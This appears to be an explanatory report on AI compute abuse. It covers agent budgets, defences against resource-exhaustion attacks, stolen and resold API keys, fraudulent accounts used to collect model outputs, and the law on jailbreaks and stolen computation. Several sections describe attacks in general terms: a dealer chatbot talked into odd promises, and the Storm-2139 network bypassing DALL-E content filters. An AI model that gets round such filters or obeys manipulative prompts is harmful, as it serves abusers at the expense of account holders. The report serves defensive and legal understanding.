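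An agent makes many requests to complete one task, so it needs a limit on the whole task. It resends its growing history at every step, so if each step adds the same amount of text, halving the number of steps cuts the total input by about three-quarters.

Some agent budgets are only advisory. Under Anthropic's *Task budgets*, Claude sees a running count of its remaining tokens and tries to finish before they run out, but it can go over. The count leaves out history that the agent resends, so it measures new work better than cost. In Anthropic's example, an agent's three requests use 19,000 tokens of its budget, although the model reads some of the text two or three times.

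Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a firm limit in dollars for agents that run on the company's own platform. The platform adds up the price of tokens, web searches and running time, and checks the total before each new request to the model. At the limit, the session pauses and keeps its work, so the customer can raise the budget and continue. A request already in progress can finish, which is why a session with a 50-cent budget might end at 53 cents. If several agents share the budget, the most it can cost is

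budget + number of agents × cost of the largest single request

With 50 agents, each midway through a 20-cent request, a session could go $10 over.

A session budget also doesn't limit how many sessions someone starts. If a deployer schedules an agent to run every hour with a budget of $20 per run, the agent can spend $480 a day. Docker's *Budget*, a guide to a tool for running agents, describes how a deployer can set a maximum cost, number of tokens or working time, but the tool has no limit by default.

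The amount is hard to choose because honest runs vary so much. Anthropic suggests measuring normal use and starting a task budget at the 99th percentile, the level that only one run in a hundred exceeds. A deployer that strictly enforced that level would interrupt about 100 of every 10,000 honest tasks, and would still let an abusive task finish if it stayed below the level.

### Loop detection and fair scheduling

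A loop detector checks the output, or the model's activations, for repeating patterns and stops the answer when it finds one. It can end a looping answer long before the output cap would. But it misses long answers that don't repeat, and it may wrongly stop a table of similar product descriptions.

Repetition is an even less reliable sign in agents. Agents often reopen the same files in expensive runs, but they also do so when they succeed. Bai and colleagues found that, on tasks every model solved, about half of the file actions by the models that used the most tokens were repeats. A detector that stopped every agent that reopened a file would end many runs that would otherwise succeed.

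Fair scheduling limits each user's share of the hardware without cutting answers short. A scheduler decides which requests the chips work on next. If ten users are active and the scheduler divides capacity equally, a user with an endless answer gets a tenth of it, and the other nine continue almost as before. *ThinkTrap* (2025) found this kind of scheduling highly effective at keeping a service available during a sustained attack.

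The scheduler protects other users but not the person paying, because the endless answer continues to add charges. It also slows down honest users with long tasks. A scheduler should count what each job has actually used, since *Jumping the Line* (2026) shows that attackers can mislead schedulers that rely on predicted answer lengths.

### How the defences perform under attack

*Chatter Attack* (2026) tested several defences against a resource attack on a simulated chat service. The paper's main measure of load rose from 2.2 with ordinary traffic to 17.4 under attack. The last column shows how much of this increase each defence removed.

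| Defence | Load under attack | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 17.4 | – |
| **Output cap** | 6.2 | 74% |
| **Monitoring for excessive reasoning** | 6.2 | 74% |
| **Blocking the attacker's internet address** | 7.4 | 66% |
| **Loop detection** | 9.1 | 55% |
| **Rate limit for each user** | 16.4 | 7% |

None of the defences returned the service to normal. The output cap, the simplest of them, did as well as any, but the load was still nearly three times the ordinary level. The rate limit did very little, probably because a few resource-heavy requests can cause the damage. Blocking the attacker's IP address worked only until the address changed, when the load rose to 19.3. These results come from one simulated service and depend on how strictly the researchers set each limit. A real provider would use several defences together.

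Few other defences have been tested even this much against an attacker. In their March 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that most methods for reducing excessive output are designed to save money in normal use. Some train models to reason more briefly, some stop the reasoning once the model is confident enough, and others use less computation on easier questions. Only a small share are explicitly designed to defend against someone trying to waste resources.

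Efficiency methods reduce the average output length, but an attacker looks for the prompts that produce the longest output. Suppose a method shortens ordinary answers by 30% but still allows some prompts to produce 100,000 tokens. The shop's normal output bill falls by 30%, but the script in the quota example still costs $240 a minute. *BenchOverflow* found that a standard reminder to be concise reduced very long answers on most of the models it tested, but the prompts were not written to override the reminder.

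Models could in principle be trained to resist these attacks, but *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* describes this as impractical for large language models because it would take too much computation and might make them worse at other tasks. The paper recommends monitoring user behaviour instead, but leaves the full design and testing of such defences to later work.

For ordinary text models, Zhang and colleagues consider scheduling and loop detection effective against attacks that would bring a service down. But they found few defences for reasoning models that never finish, and almost none for agents, whose resource use can build up across tools and other agents while the final answer looks normal. Researchers also lack a standard test for attacks and defences, so Zhang and colleagues propose measuring each by its effects on the model's output, the hardware and the service, because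 a defence that shortens answers may still leave other users waiting.

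## What happens when access to a model is stolen, resold or shared?

A spending cap or token quota stops a job that grows too large, but it doesn't identify who is running it. Someone who has stolen the furniture shop's key might use it to summarize a news article or draw a cat. Both requests are harmless and might cost only a few cents each, but the shop never agreed to pay for them.

### Stolen keys and cloud accounts

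"LLMjacking" is security firms' term for using stolen keys or cloud accounts to run language models. The cloud-security company Sysdig first described it in May 2024, after observing attackers use stolen credentials to seek access to models on ten hosted services. The attackers intended to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid the bill.

Sysdig warned that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. This was a calculation, and nobody had received such a bill. It assumed that an attacker used Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, at its full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four cloud regions, at an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens:

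500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

To reach that figure, the attacker would have to use the whole quota all day without anyone noticing. The cost could be higher, because the figure uses an average price that assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. If every token were output, at $0.024 per 1,000, the same calculation would give $69,120.

Sysdig later raised its estimate to as much as $100,000 a day. The same research included a real victim who owed $30,000 after three hours, according to the trade news site MSSP Alert. At that rate, a full day would have cost $240,000. These estimates depend on the prices and quotas of the models an attacker can reach, so they go out of date quickly.

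More recent figures are based on actual charges. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, the company's incident-response unit, reports fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Charges have exceeded $100,000 a day, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026), and Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports totals of up to $1 million for some businesses. Companies tend to call in incident responders for serious incidents, so these figures are a poor guide to the typical loss.

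One of the largest thefts occurred in March 2026, when attackers stole a key from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and used $600,000 of credits. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that METR wasn't paying for the tokens and that nobody noticed for weeks. The theft may have gone unnoticed partly because there was no bill. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated the theft as a near miss and increased its spending on security. The supplier still had to cover the cost of the computation, which was probably less than $600,000 because list prices normally include a margin.

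A customer can also lose a key through another company's mistake. In November 2026, the cloud host Railway disclosed that attackers had stolen its customers' AI keys and run up about $740,000 in charges. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* attributes the theft to a previously unknown flaw in the systems Railway uses to build customers' software. Customers could have lost their keys even if their own computers were perfectly secure. eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026) also reports the $740,000 figure, which is Railway's own total for its customers.

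### Old keys that began to work for Gemini

For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret, so many companies used them openly. When Google added its Gemini models, some of those keys started to work for Gemini as well, and could be used to run up a bill for AI. Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (February 2026) that the security company Truffle Security had found nearly 3,000 such keys, including some that belonged to Google.

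That same month, a three-developer startup in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month got a bill for $82,314. According to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*, someone had used its Google Cloud key for two days, mostly to generate images and text with Gemini 3 Pro. The developers deleted their keys and turned Gemini off, but TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that they had received no meaningful resolution from Google.

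Other customers had similar experiences over the next few months. Two described theirs on Google's developer forum, in *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* and *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* and Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* reported two more cases.

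| Customer | Bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner of an idle prototype, April 2026** | About $6,000 in 40 minutes | Google's automated systems suspended the project shortly afterwards |
| **Developer with spending caps, reported in May 2026** | $10,138 within minutes | Google said it found no evidence of fraud, and had refused a refund when The Register reported the case |
| **Family tyre shop in Brazil, June 2026** | $14,000 | The billing data took ten hours to appear, and the family said it couldn't pay |
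| **Customer with a $7 budget** | About $18,000 | The charges passed a $1,400 spending cap |

Customers say they received these charges, so the charges are better evidence of harm than Sysdig's calculation. But they can't show how common such bills are, because a customer with a small loss or a quick refund has little reason to tell a reporter.

The $18,000 bill came from about 60,000 requests averaging 30 cents each, so checking each request on its own would probably not have stopped any of them.

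The developer with spending caps saw another $5,000 in charges appear in five minutes while he was looking for the source. At $1,000 a minute, the ten-minute delay in Google's billing data would allow $10,000 of charges, close to his final bill. Nearly all of that bill came from video and image services he had never used.

Google eventually required customers to restrict any unrestricted keys by June 19, 2026. For the tyre shop, the deadline came nine days too late.

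### Resold access

Some thieves use stolen access themselves, and others sell it. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI systems, about 972 a day. Pillar called the campaign Operation Bizarre Bazaar and, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, traced it to three connected groups that found exposed systems, tested them and sold access to them. Decoys have no customers or AI bills, so the session count measures attempted attacks, not losses. One persistent group can also account for thousands of sessions.

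Some buyers want a model to help them commit other crimes. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Because the agency grouped resellers with open models, its statement doesn't show how many of the attacks used resold access. It also warned that attackers could now find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

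Reselling stolen access weakens the account checks that providers rely on when a prompt is ambiguous. The provider sees the victim's payment history, and perhaps the victim's approval for security work, while a stranger writes the prompts. If the stranger asks for something prohibited, the victim may get the warning or the ban. Before a provider can act against the reseller, it has to work out that someone other than the customer is using the account. Microsoft has gone to court over one scheme that resold access to its AI services.

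### Networks of false accounts

A reseller can open accounts under false names instead of stealing access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said the companies were using the answers to train their own models, and that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

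The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic student could reach in a term. A per-account limit strict enough to stop the collection would therefore also interrupt many ordinary customers. The provider can detect the pattern only by comparing accounts and finding that thousands share payment details or send closely related requests.

Anthropic's figures are counts of exchanges and don't measure losses. Some of the account holders may have paid for their tokens, in which case the computation was not stolen and the main harm was the copying. Anthropic responded by building better detection and tightening its checks on education, security-research and startup accounts. People had often set up false accounts in these categories.

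### Shared subscriptions

A shared subscription is a real, paid account used by more people than the provider agreed to serve. Flat fees make sharing attractive. If five friends share a $200 monthly plan and each uses $60 of computation a month, the provider supplies $300 of computation for $200. If the plan instead caps usage at $150 of computation, the friends can still share it, but they get $30 each and the provider's cost stays below the fee.

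Anthropic announced new weekly limits in July 2025 because, it said, some subscribers were running its coding agent, Claude Code, continuously in the background, and others were sharing accounts or reselling access. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. Anthropic expected the limits, which began on August 28, to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

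A weekly limit protects privacy better than tracking users' devices and locations, because it doesn't require finding out who is typing. But it treats five friends who share a login the same as one programmer who works long hours, though only the friends have broken the rules. The customer with the enormous usage may not have broken any either, since Anthropic had sold a plan whose limits allowed it.

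### Free bots with other jobs

Anyone can use the furniture shop's assistant, so a visitor who asks it for help with homework hasn't stolen a key or lied about who they are. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, found that its sales assistant, which ran on ChatGPT, would write computer code. One visitor also got it to agree to sell a new car for a dollar. The dealer took the assistant offline.

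The computation in that case probably cost little. Even at Claude Fable 5.2's price, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $400, and most shops would use a cheaper model. Off-purpose use becomes expensive mainly when someone automates it, as with the script that translates novels.

This is the only kind of misuse here that a topic filter on the prompt can often catch. The shop could also require visitors to log in so that it can limit each person's use, but a customer who only wants to know whether a sofa fits through a door might leave rather than create an account.

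### Controls on keys and accounts

For the other kinds, the useful controls concern the key or the account. Each works against some of them and costs honest customers something.

| Control | Where it helps | Where it does little | What it costs honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Key scope** | Keys meant for another service | Keys stolen from a program that needs the model | Setup work, and failures when a restriction is too narrow |
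| **Rotation and revocation** | Thefts that nobody has noticed | Thefts that do their damage in hours | Programs stop until someone installs the new key |
| **Usage anomalies** | Sudden jumps in spending | Small thefts from large customers | Records of their habits, and interruptions when business is unusually good |
| **Identity checks** | Networks of false accounts | Keys stolen from verified customers | Personal data in the provider's hands, and exclusion of people without the right documents |
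| **Account closure** | Accounts that the abuser owns | Abusers with many more accounts | Loss of service for victims and for people flagged by mistake |

Key scope means limiting what a key can do. If the tyre shop's key had worked only for maps, nobody could have used it to run Gemini. The Railway thefts are different because those customers' programs needed keys that could call AI models. Restricting where a key works can help in such cases, but this has failed too. TechRadar's *$15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes a Japanese company that lost about $128,000 even though it had restricted access by internet address.

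Rotation means replacing keys regularly. If a company replaces its keys every T days and a theft is equally likely on any day, a stolen key will work for another T/2 days on average, or 45 days on a 90-day schedule. Frequent rotation could have shortened the METR theft, which lasted for weeks. But the Mexican startup lost $82,314 in two days, and even weekly rotation leaves a thief with three and a half days on average.

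A company that knows a key has leaked should cancel it immediately rather than wait for its scheduled replacement. In May 2026, the team behind LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI developers use, accidentally published a file containing an important key. They noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key, although doing so would have inconvenienced the maintainers of the programs that used it for only an afternoon. In October, an attacker used the key to take over the project's code and distribute a malicious version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach.

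Anomaly checks compare an account's use with its past use. The startup in Mexico normally spent about $6 a day, and the thief spent about $41,000 a day, nearly 7,000 times as much. Almost any threshold would have caught this, and one of the developers argued that Google should automatically pause or verify such charges. The check is much less useful for a company that spends $100,000 a day, where an extra $6,000 could be ordinary daily variation.

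The check also has to be fast. One developer in TechRadar's article revoked a key within minutes of receiving a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because the billing system lagged. Providers count tokens almost immediately when they enforce quotas, so a check on token counts could act much sooner than one based on billing. It could usually rely on the times, amounts and locations of use without reading any prompts, although even that data shows when a customer's staff work and where they travel.

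Identity checks make false accounts harder to open in bulk. Some customers will readily provide a phone number or payment card, but a passport scan is more to ask, since a breach could expose it and some people who have done nothing wrong need to stay anonymous. Identity checks would not have helped METR or Railway's customers, because their accounts were genuine and the thieves used valid keys.

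Closing an account stops the charges, but it can also take the victim's service offline. Google's suspension of the prototype did no such harm because nobody was using it. When a business is using the account, it is usually better to cancel only the stolen key, if the provider can identify it. Closing a network of 20,000 false accounts at 100 a day would take 200 days, even if the network opened no new ones. The provider has to find linked accounts and close them together, which risks closing the accounts of innocent customers who share an office connection or a payment service with the network.

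## Who is legally responsible for the computation consumed?

Contracts usually decide who pays for a model's computation, and criminal law decides whether the person who used it committed an offence. The payer and the offender are often different, as when a thief uses a furniture shop's API key and the provider bills the shop.

The table gives the likely legal position in four common situations. The law is clearest for stolen keys. It is least clear for jailbreaks, because no court is known to have decided whether a jailbreak by itself breaks a computer-misuse law.

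| Situation | Who owes the provider | Who may sue | Is a crime likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A paying user sends costly but permitted prompts** | The user | The provider, if the user doesn't pay | No, unless the user sets out to disrupt the service |
| **A user jailbreaks a model** | Whoever holds the account | The provider, for breach of contract | Uncertain for the jailbreak, though using the answer may be a crime |
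| **An outsider runs up a deployer's bill through its public assistant** | The deployer | The deployer, if it can identify the outsider | Only if the outsider disrupts the service or tries to |
| **A thief uses someone's key** | Usually the key's owner, unless the provider waives the charges | The owner and the provider | Yes |

### Contracts and the bill

A customer agrees to pay for what its account uses, and most contracts also make it responsible for the people it gives access to. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing against people accused of stealing access keys, quotes the terms for Azure, the Microsoft cloud service that hosts OpenAI's models. Under those terms, the customer must control its users' access and "is responsible for any use of the Products that does not comply" with the agreement. The customer may not "work around any technical limitations",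 which covers both safety filters and quotas, and may not rent or lend the service to anyone else.

Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services goes further by requiring customers to look for fraudulent behaviour by their users and to set "strong technical limits on inputs and outputs" against misuse beyond the application's purpose. If the furniture shop ran its assistant on Azure with no output cap and no topic filter, Microsoft could answer a complaint about the novels by pointing out that the shop had agreed to prevent such misuse.

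The other large companies had similar rules in the terms they published up to 2025. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited users from circumventing rate limits or bypassing safety measures, and made them responsible for all activity under their accounts. Anthropic's consumer terms also made users responsible for all account activity, and its usage policy banned deliberate jailbreaking without the company's permission. Google banned attempts to get around its safety filters and API limits, and made cloud customers responsible for securing their credentials.

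A rule that makes customers responsible for "all activity" under their account favours the provider when someone steals a key, because it covers the thief's requests. The Azure clause that Microsoft quotes makes the customer responsible for use that breaks the agreement, but doesn't specify who pays for an unauthorized user's tokens. Consumer-protection law in some countries can override unfair terms. Providers sometimes waive charges, but Google had refused a refund to one of the customers with an unexpected Gemini bill.

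### Computer misuse in US law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Five of the offences in its text, published in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, could apply to the use of a model.

| Provision | What it prohibits | Is unauthorized access required? |
|---|---|---|
| **(a)(2)** | Obtaining information from a computer | Yes, or access beyond what the person is authorized to have |
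| **(a)(4)** | Obtaining something of value through fraud | Yes, or access beyond what the person is authorized to have |
| **(a)(5)(A)** | Sending data or commands that intentionally cause damage | No, but the damage must be unauthorized |
| **(a)(5)(C)** | Causing damage and loss after intentionally getting in | Yes |
| **(a)(6)** | Trafficking in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud | No, the trafficking is enough |

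The fraud offence doesn't apply when the person obtained only the use of the computer, unless that use was worth more than $5,000 in a year. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, $5,000 buys 125 million output tokens. A script that costs $240 a minute would pass the threshold in about 21 minutes, while one held to $4 a minute by a token quota would take about 21 hours. The Act doesn't specify whether to value the tokens at the list price or at what they cost the provider to produce, which could matter when the value is close to $5,000.

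Under the Act, "damage" includes corrupting data or software and making a system or its data less available. Making a service unavailable therefore counts as damage, even if nobody deletes a file. Denial of wallet, which runs up a bill while the service works normally, doesn't obviously count.

Victims can also sue under the Act, but normally only if their loss reached $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to the offence and restoring the system, and revenue lost because of an interruption. Victims have two years to sue from the date of the act or the discovery of the damage.

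### Van Buren and the open gate

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in a case about a Georgia police sergeant, Nathan Van Buren, who had used his valid login to look up a license plate for money, against his department's rules. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, and he received an 18-month sentence. *Van Buren v. United States* (Barrett, 2021) held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to obtain license-plate records from that database, whatever his reasons.

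Under her "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. An employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X exceeds their access by opening Folder X, but not by opening Folder Y for a purpose that company policy forbids, such as helping with a job application at a rival firm. The government had argued that a clearly stated limit on purpose should count too, and the dissenting justices favoured a broader reading.

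The visitor who has the furniture shop's assistant translate novels is in a similar position to Van Buren. The shop has given the public access to its assistant, and a notice limiting it to questions about furniture restricts only the purpose for which visitors may use that access. After *Van Buren*, ignoring the notice is unlikely to be a federal crime by itself.

In a footnote to the ruling, Barrett declined to decide whether a gate must be technical or can also be contractual. Another footnote connects the test to the Act's ban on trafficking in passwords. According to a commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this hints that the gate might depend on authentication, meaning a check on who the user is, such as a password. An API key is clearly such a check, but a safety classifier isn't, because it judges the request rather than the user's identity.

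### The law in the UK and the EU

Under section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they do something to a computer that they know is unauthorized, and they either intend it to impair the computer's operation or hinder access to a program or data, or are reckless about whether it will. The impairment can be temporary, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

An English case from 2006, *DPP v Lennon*, shows how section 3 can apply to messages that are individually harmless. A teenager had sent about five million emails to his former employer. A magistrates' judge found no case to answer, reasoning that an email server exists to receive emails. The High Court disagreed, holding that a server's owner consents to ordinary mail but not to messages sent to interrupt the system. The court was applying an older version of section 3, but the question of consent is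 much the same for a flood of prompts.

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems required member states to make the offences it defines part of national law by September 2015. Article 3 covers intentionally accessing a system without right by getting past a security measure. Article 4 covers seriously hindering or interrupting a system by entering or transmitting data, intentionally and without right. Both articles allow exceptions for minor cases, and national laws may be stricter.

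Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, breaking terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if those terms are the only reason the access was unauthorized. On this point the recitals are close to *Van Buren*. But member states write and apply their own criminal law, so a recital gives less protection than a ruling by a country's highest court.

### A customer with costly but permitted prompts

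A publisher that translates 500 novels through its own account owes the provider for every token, even if the model reasons for longer than the publisher expected, because providers charge for tokens rather than finished work. The provider can refuse further requests or lower the publisher's quota, but it would have little basis to sue a customer for using what it offered to sell.

With a flat-fee plan, the provider bears any cost above the fee. The Claude Code subscriber who used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan owed only $200, unless a term of the plan made him liable for more. A subscriber who resells access or shares a login against the rules breaches the contract. The provider could in principle claim its losses, but closing the account is much cheaper than going to court.

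A paying customer could still commit a crime by trying to disrupt the service, because the CFAA offence of intentional damage doesn't require unauthorized access. Prosecutors would have to prove that the customer chose prompts to exhaust the provider's capacity and keep other people out, and that the service became less available as a result. A first offence carries up to ten years in prison if it causes at least $5,000 of loss or another harm listed in the statute, and up to one year otherwise.

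The publisher may slow the service for others as much as this customer does, but their intent differs. UK law also covers recklessness, but the prosecution must still show that the person knew the act was unauthorized. A heavy user who stays within the quotas and pays the bill has good reason to think that the provider consents.

### A user who jailbreaks a model

The account holder still pays for the computation after a jailbreak. Someone who jailbreaks a model through their own account owes for the tokens. If a visitor gets weapon instructions from a furniture shop's chatbot, the shop owes a few cents for the answer. The shop may also have to explain the incident to the provider, since terms like Microsoft's make it responsible for prohibited use by its visitors.

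The provider can close a jailbreaker's account and sue for breach of contract. Its damages would usually be small, because the jailbreaker has paid for the computation and the answer mostly harms other people.

Whether a jailbreak is a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether a safety classifier counts as a restriction on access. A prosecutor could argue that the classifier is a technical barrier and not just a written policy, so someone who gets past it has entered a closed area. The defence would reply that the user had permission to send prompts and never left the area open to them. It could also argue that the Act covers obtaining information "in the computer", whereas the model composed its answer on request.

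If gates depend on authentication, the defence has the better argument. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are Anthropic's two versions of the same underlying model. Someone who steals a security researcher's login to Mythos passes an identity check that should have kept them out, while someone who jailbreaks Fable uses their own login throughout. The theft is much easier to prosecute, even though the jailbreak may produce equally dangerous answers.

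UK law may be less favourable to the jailbreaker. Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". A provider could argue that it consents to ordinary prompts but not to jailbreaks. In the EU, a prosecutor could call the classifier a security measure, while the defence could rely on the recital about terms of service. No court is known to have ruled on these arguments.

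Content obtained from a model can be illegal even if the method used to obtain it is legal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues to protect people who test AI systems, warns that knowingly asking a model for certain kinds of content can be a crime in some jurisdictions. This applies particularly to systems that make images or video.

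### An outsider who runs up the shop's bill

If someone uses a script to translate novels through a furniture shop's public assistant, the shop owes the model provider for the computation, because the provider processed requests sent by the shop's own software. The shop can try to recover the money from whoever ran the script, but it must first identify them, and it may have only an IP address.

Even if the shop can identify the outsider, it has no easy claim in the US. The outsider entered through a public page, so the access was probably authorized. If the outsider only wanted free translations, they didn't intend to damage anything. The shop might have a claim for breach of its website's terms, if the outsider agreed to them, or for unjust enrichment, which requires someone to return a benefit they have unfairly kept.

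Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property, including computers. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had emailed thousands of its staff, because the messages had neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired how they worked. The shop's claim would also be harder to make because the computers belong to the provider.

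The legal position changes if the outsider wants to hurt the shop. Suppose a rival sends long requests until the shop reaches its monthly spending cap and the assistant goes offline. That outage is much closer to "damage" under the CFAA than a large bill would be. The rival would have a weak defence in arguing that the shop's own cap switched the assistant off, because the rival was trying to trigger it. Without a cap, the shop might lose far more money yet have a weaker case under the Act. No court is known to have considered denial of wallet in this form.

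UK law fits this attack better. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers hindering access to a program, which an attacker does by triggering a spending cap that takes the assistant offline. Recklessness is enough. *Lennon* would also help the prosecution, because a shop that invites questions about sofas is unlikely to have consented to requests meant to exhaust its budget. In the EU, the prosecution would have to show that the attack seriously hindered the system.

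A US shop that wants to sue under the CFAA also has to show $5,000 of loss, and it is doubtful whether the token bill counts. The definition of loss begins broadly, with "any reasonable cost to any victim", but in *Van Buren* Justice Barrett read the definitions of damage and loss as focused on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A shop that paid $6,000 to investigate an attack would have a stronger claim than one that received a $14,000 token bill and fixed the problem in an afternoon.

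If the shop blames the provider for not stopping the script, the CFAA doesn't help either, because it rules out suits for negligent design of hardware or software. The shop would have to rely on its contract, which the provider wrote, or on national rules against unfair terms.

### A thief with someone's key

Using a stolen key is the clearest crime of the four, because the key controls access and the thief has no permission to use it. In the US, a thief who obtains answers from the model probably commits the information offence, whatever the answers cost. A thief who consumes more than $5,000 of computation in a year may also commit the fraud offence, which carries up to five years in prison for a first conviction. Selling the key is a separate offence if the seller intends to defraud.

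The same conduct is unauthorized access under section 1 of the UK Act, and access without right under the EU directive. The CFAA also covers computers outside the United States if their use affects US commerce or communication, so it may apply to a thief abroad who uses a foreign data centre, although that doesn't mean the thief can be arrested.

The owner of a stolen key may have to pay the provider long before anyone identifies the thief. If the provider forgives the charges, as the supplier in effect did with METR's free credits, it bears the cost of the computation. Both the owner and the provider can sue the thief, but the provider is usually better placed to sue because it has the records and the lawyers. Microsoft's suit is the best-documented example.

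### The Storm-2139 case

According to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people under seal in December 2024 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The court made the case public in mid-January. Microsoft calls their network Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three groups in the network. Creators wrote the software, providers adapted it and sold access, and users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. In February 2025 the company named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, whose names it withheld because of possible criminal investigations.

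According to Microsoft's complaint, the defendants used API keys stolen from Azure customers to reach OpenAI's image model DALL-E. Their software sent requests that looked like the customers' own and helped users get around the content filters. They made thousands of harmful images, mainly between July and September 2024, and stopped when Microsoft replaced the stolen credentials. The complaint also accuses them of knowingly draining those customers' balances. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

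Microsoft made seven claims.

| Claim | What Microsoft says the defendants did |
|---|---|
| **CFAA** | Entered Azure's computers without authorization and caused damage and loss |
| **Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention** | Got around the key system and content filters that control access to copyrighted software |
| **DMCA, trafficking** | Supplied tools made for that purpose |
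| **Lanham Act** | Spread images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source |
| **Racketeering (RICO)** | Ran a continuing enterprise based on fraud |
| **Trespass to chattels** | Burdened Microsoft's computers without permission |
| **Tortious interference** | Disrupted Microsoft's contracts by draining customers' accounts |

The CFAA claim depends on the stolen keys, not on whether anyone made a forbidden image. Microsoft says three of the defendants used the stolen access but did not appear to create anything that broke its content rules, so they are accused only of stealing computation.

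To meet the CFAA's $5,000 loss threshold, Microsoft cited months of work by its staff and outside lawyers, and said the stolen services alone were worth more than that. The investigation costs are more likely to count, because the Act expressly includes the cost of responding to an offence. Microsoft also asked for punitive damages under the Act, although the Act limits a victim to economic damages when the $5,000 loss is the only qualifying harm.

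The circumvention claim matters more for jailbreaks. The DMCA prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Microsoft argues that its filtering software is copyrighted and that the defendants, by defeating the filters, gained access to parts of Azure's software otherwise closed to them. If a court accepted this argument, someone who jailbreaks a model through their own paid account might violate the DMCA even if *Van Buren* protects them from the CFAA.

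The circumvention argument is weak for an ordinary jailbreak, because the user wants the model's answer rather than the filter's code and never gets a copy of the model or the filter. In the Storm-2139 case, the keys were stolen, so a court could find circumvention of the key system without deciding whether bypassing the filters also counts.

The DMCA claims could also be worth more than the computation. The law allows $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts. For 2,500 acts, damages would be $500,000 to $6.25 million, and Microsoft seeks the same amount again for trafficking. Under the racketeering law, it could recover three times its actual losses.

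The relief Microsoft has obtained is narrower. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a federal judge authorized Microsoft to seize a website used in the scheme. The company could then redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court also let Microsoft start gathering evidence early, which probably helped it identify the defendants. By February 2025, Microsoft had a preliminary injunction (a court order that applies while a case continues) and was preparing to refer people to prosecutors in the US and abroad.

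No final judgment in the case is publicly known. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its own cases, had entries up to June 2026 but reported only the seizure for this one. It also mentioned arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other cases, so Microsoft would probably have added any arrest or conviction here.

If the defendants never appear, the case may end in a default judgment. Microsoft requested one in an older suit against unnamed defendants in the same court, *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8*, where O'Grady (2015) adopted a magistrate judge's report on the company's motion. A default judgment could help Microsoft keep the seized site, but it would be a poor guide to whether getting past a content filter is illegal, because nobody would have argued the other side.

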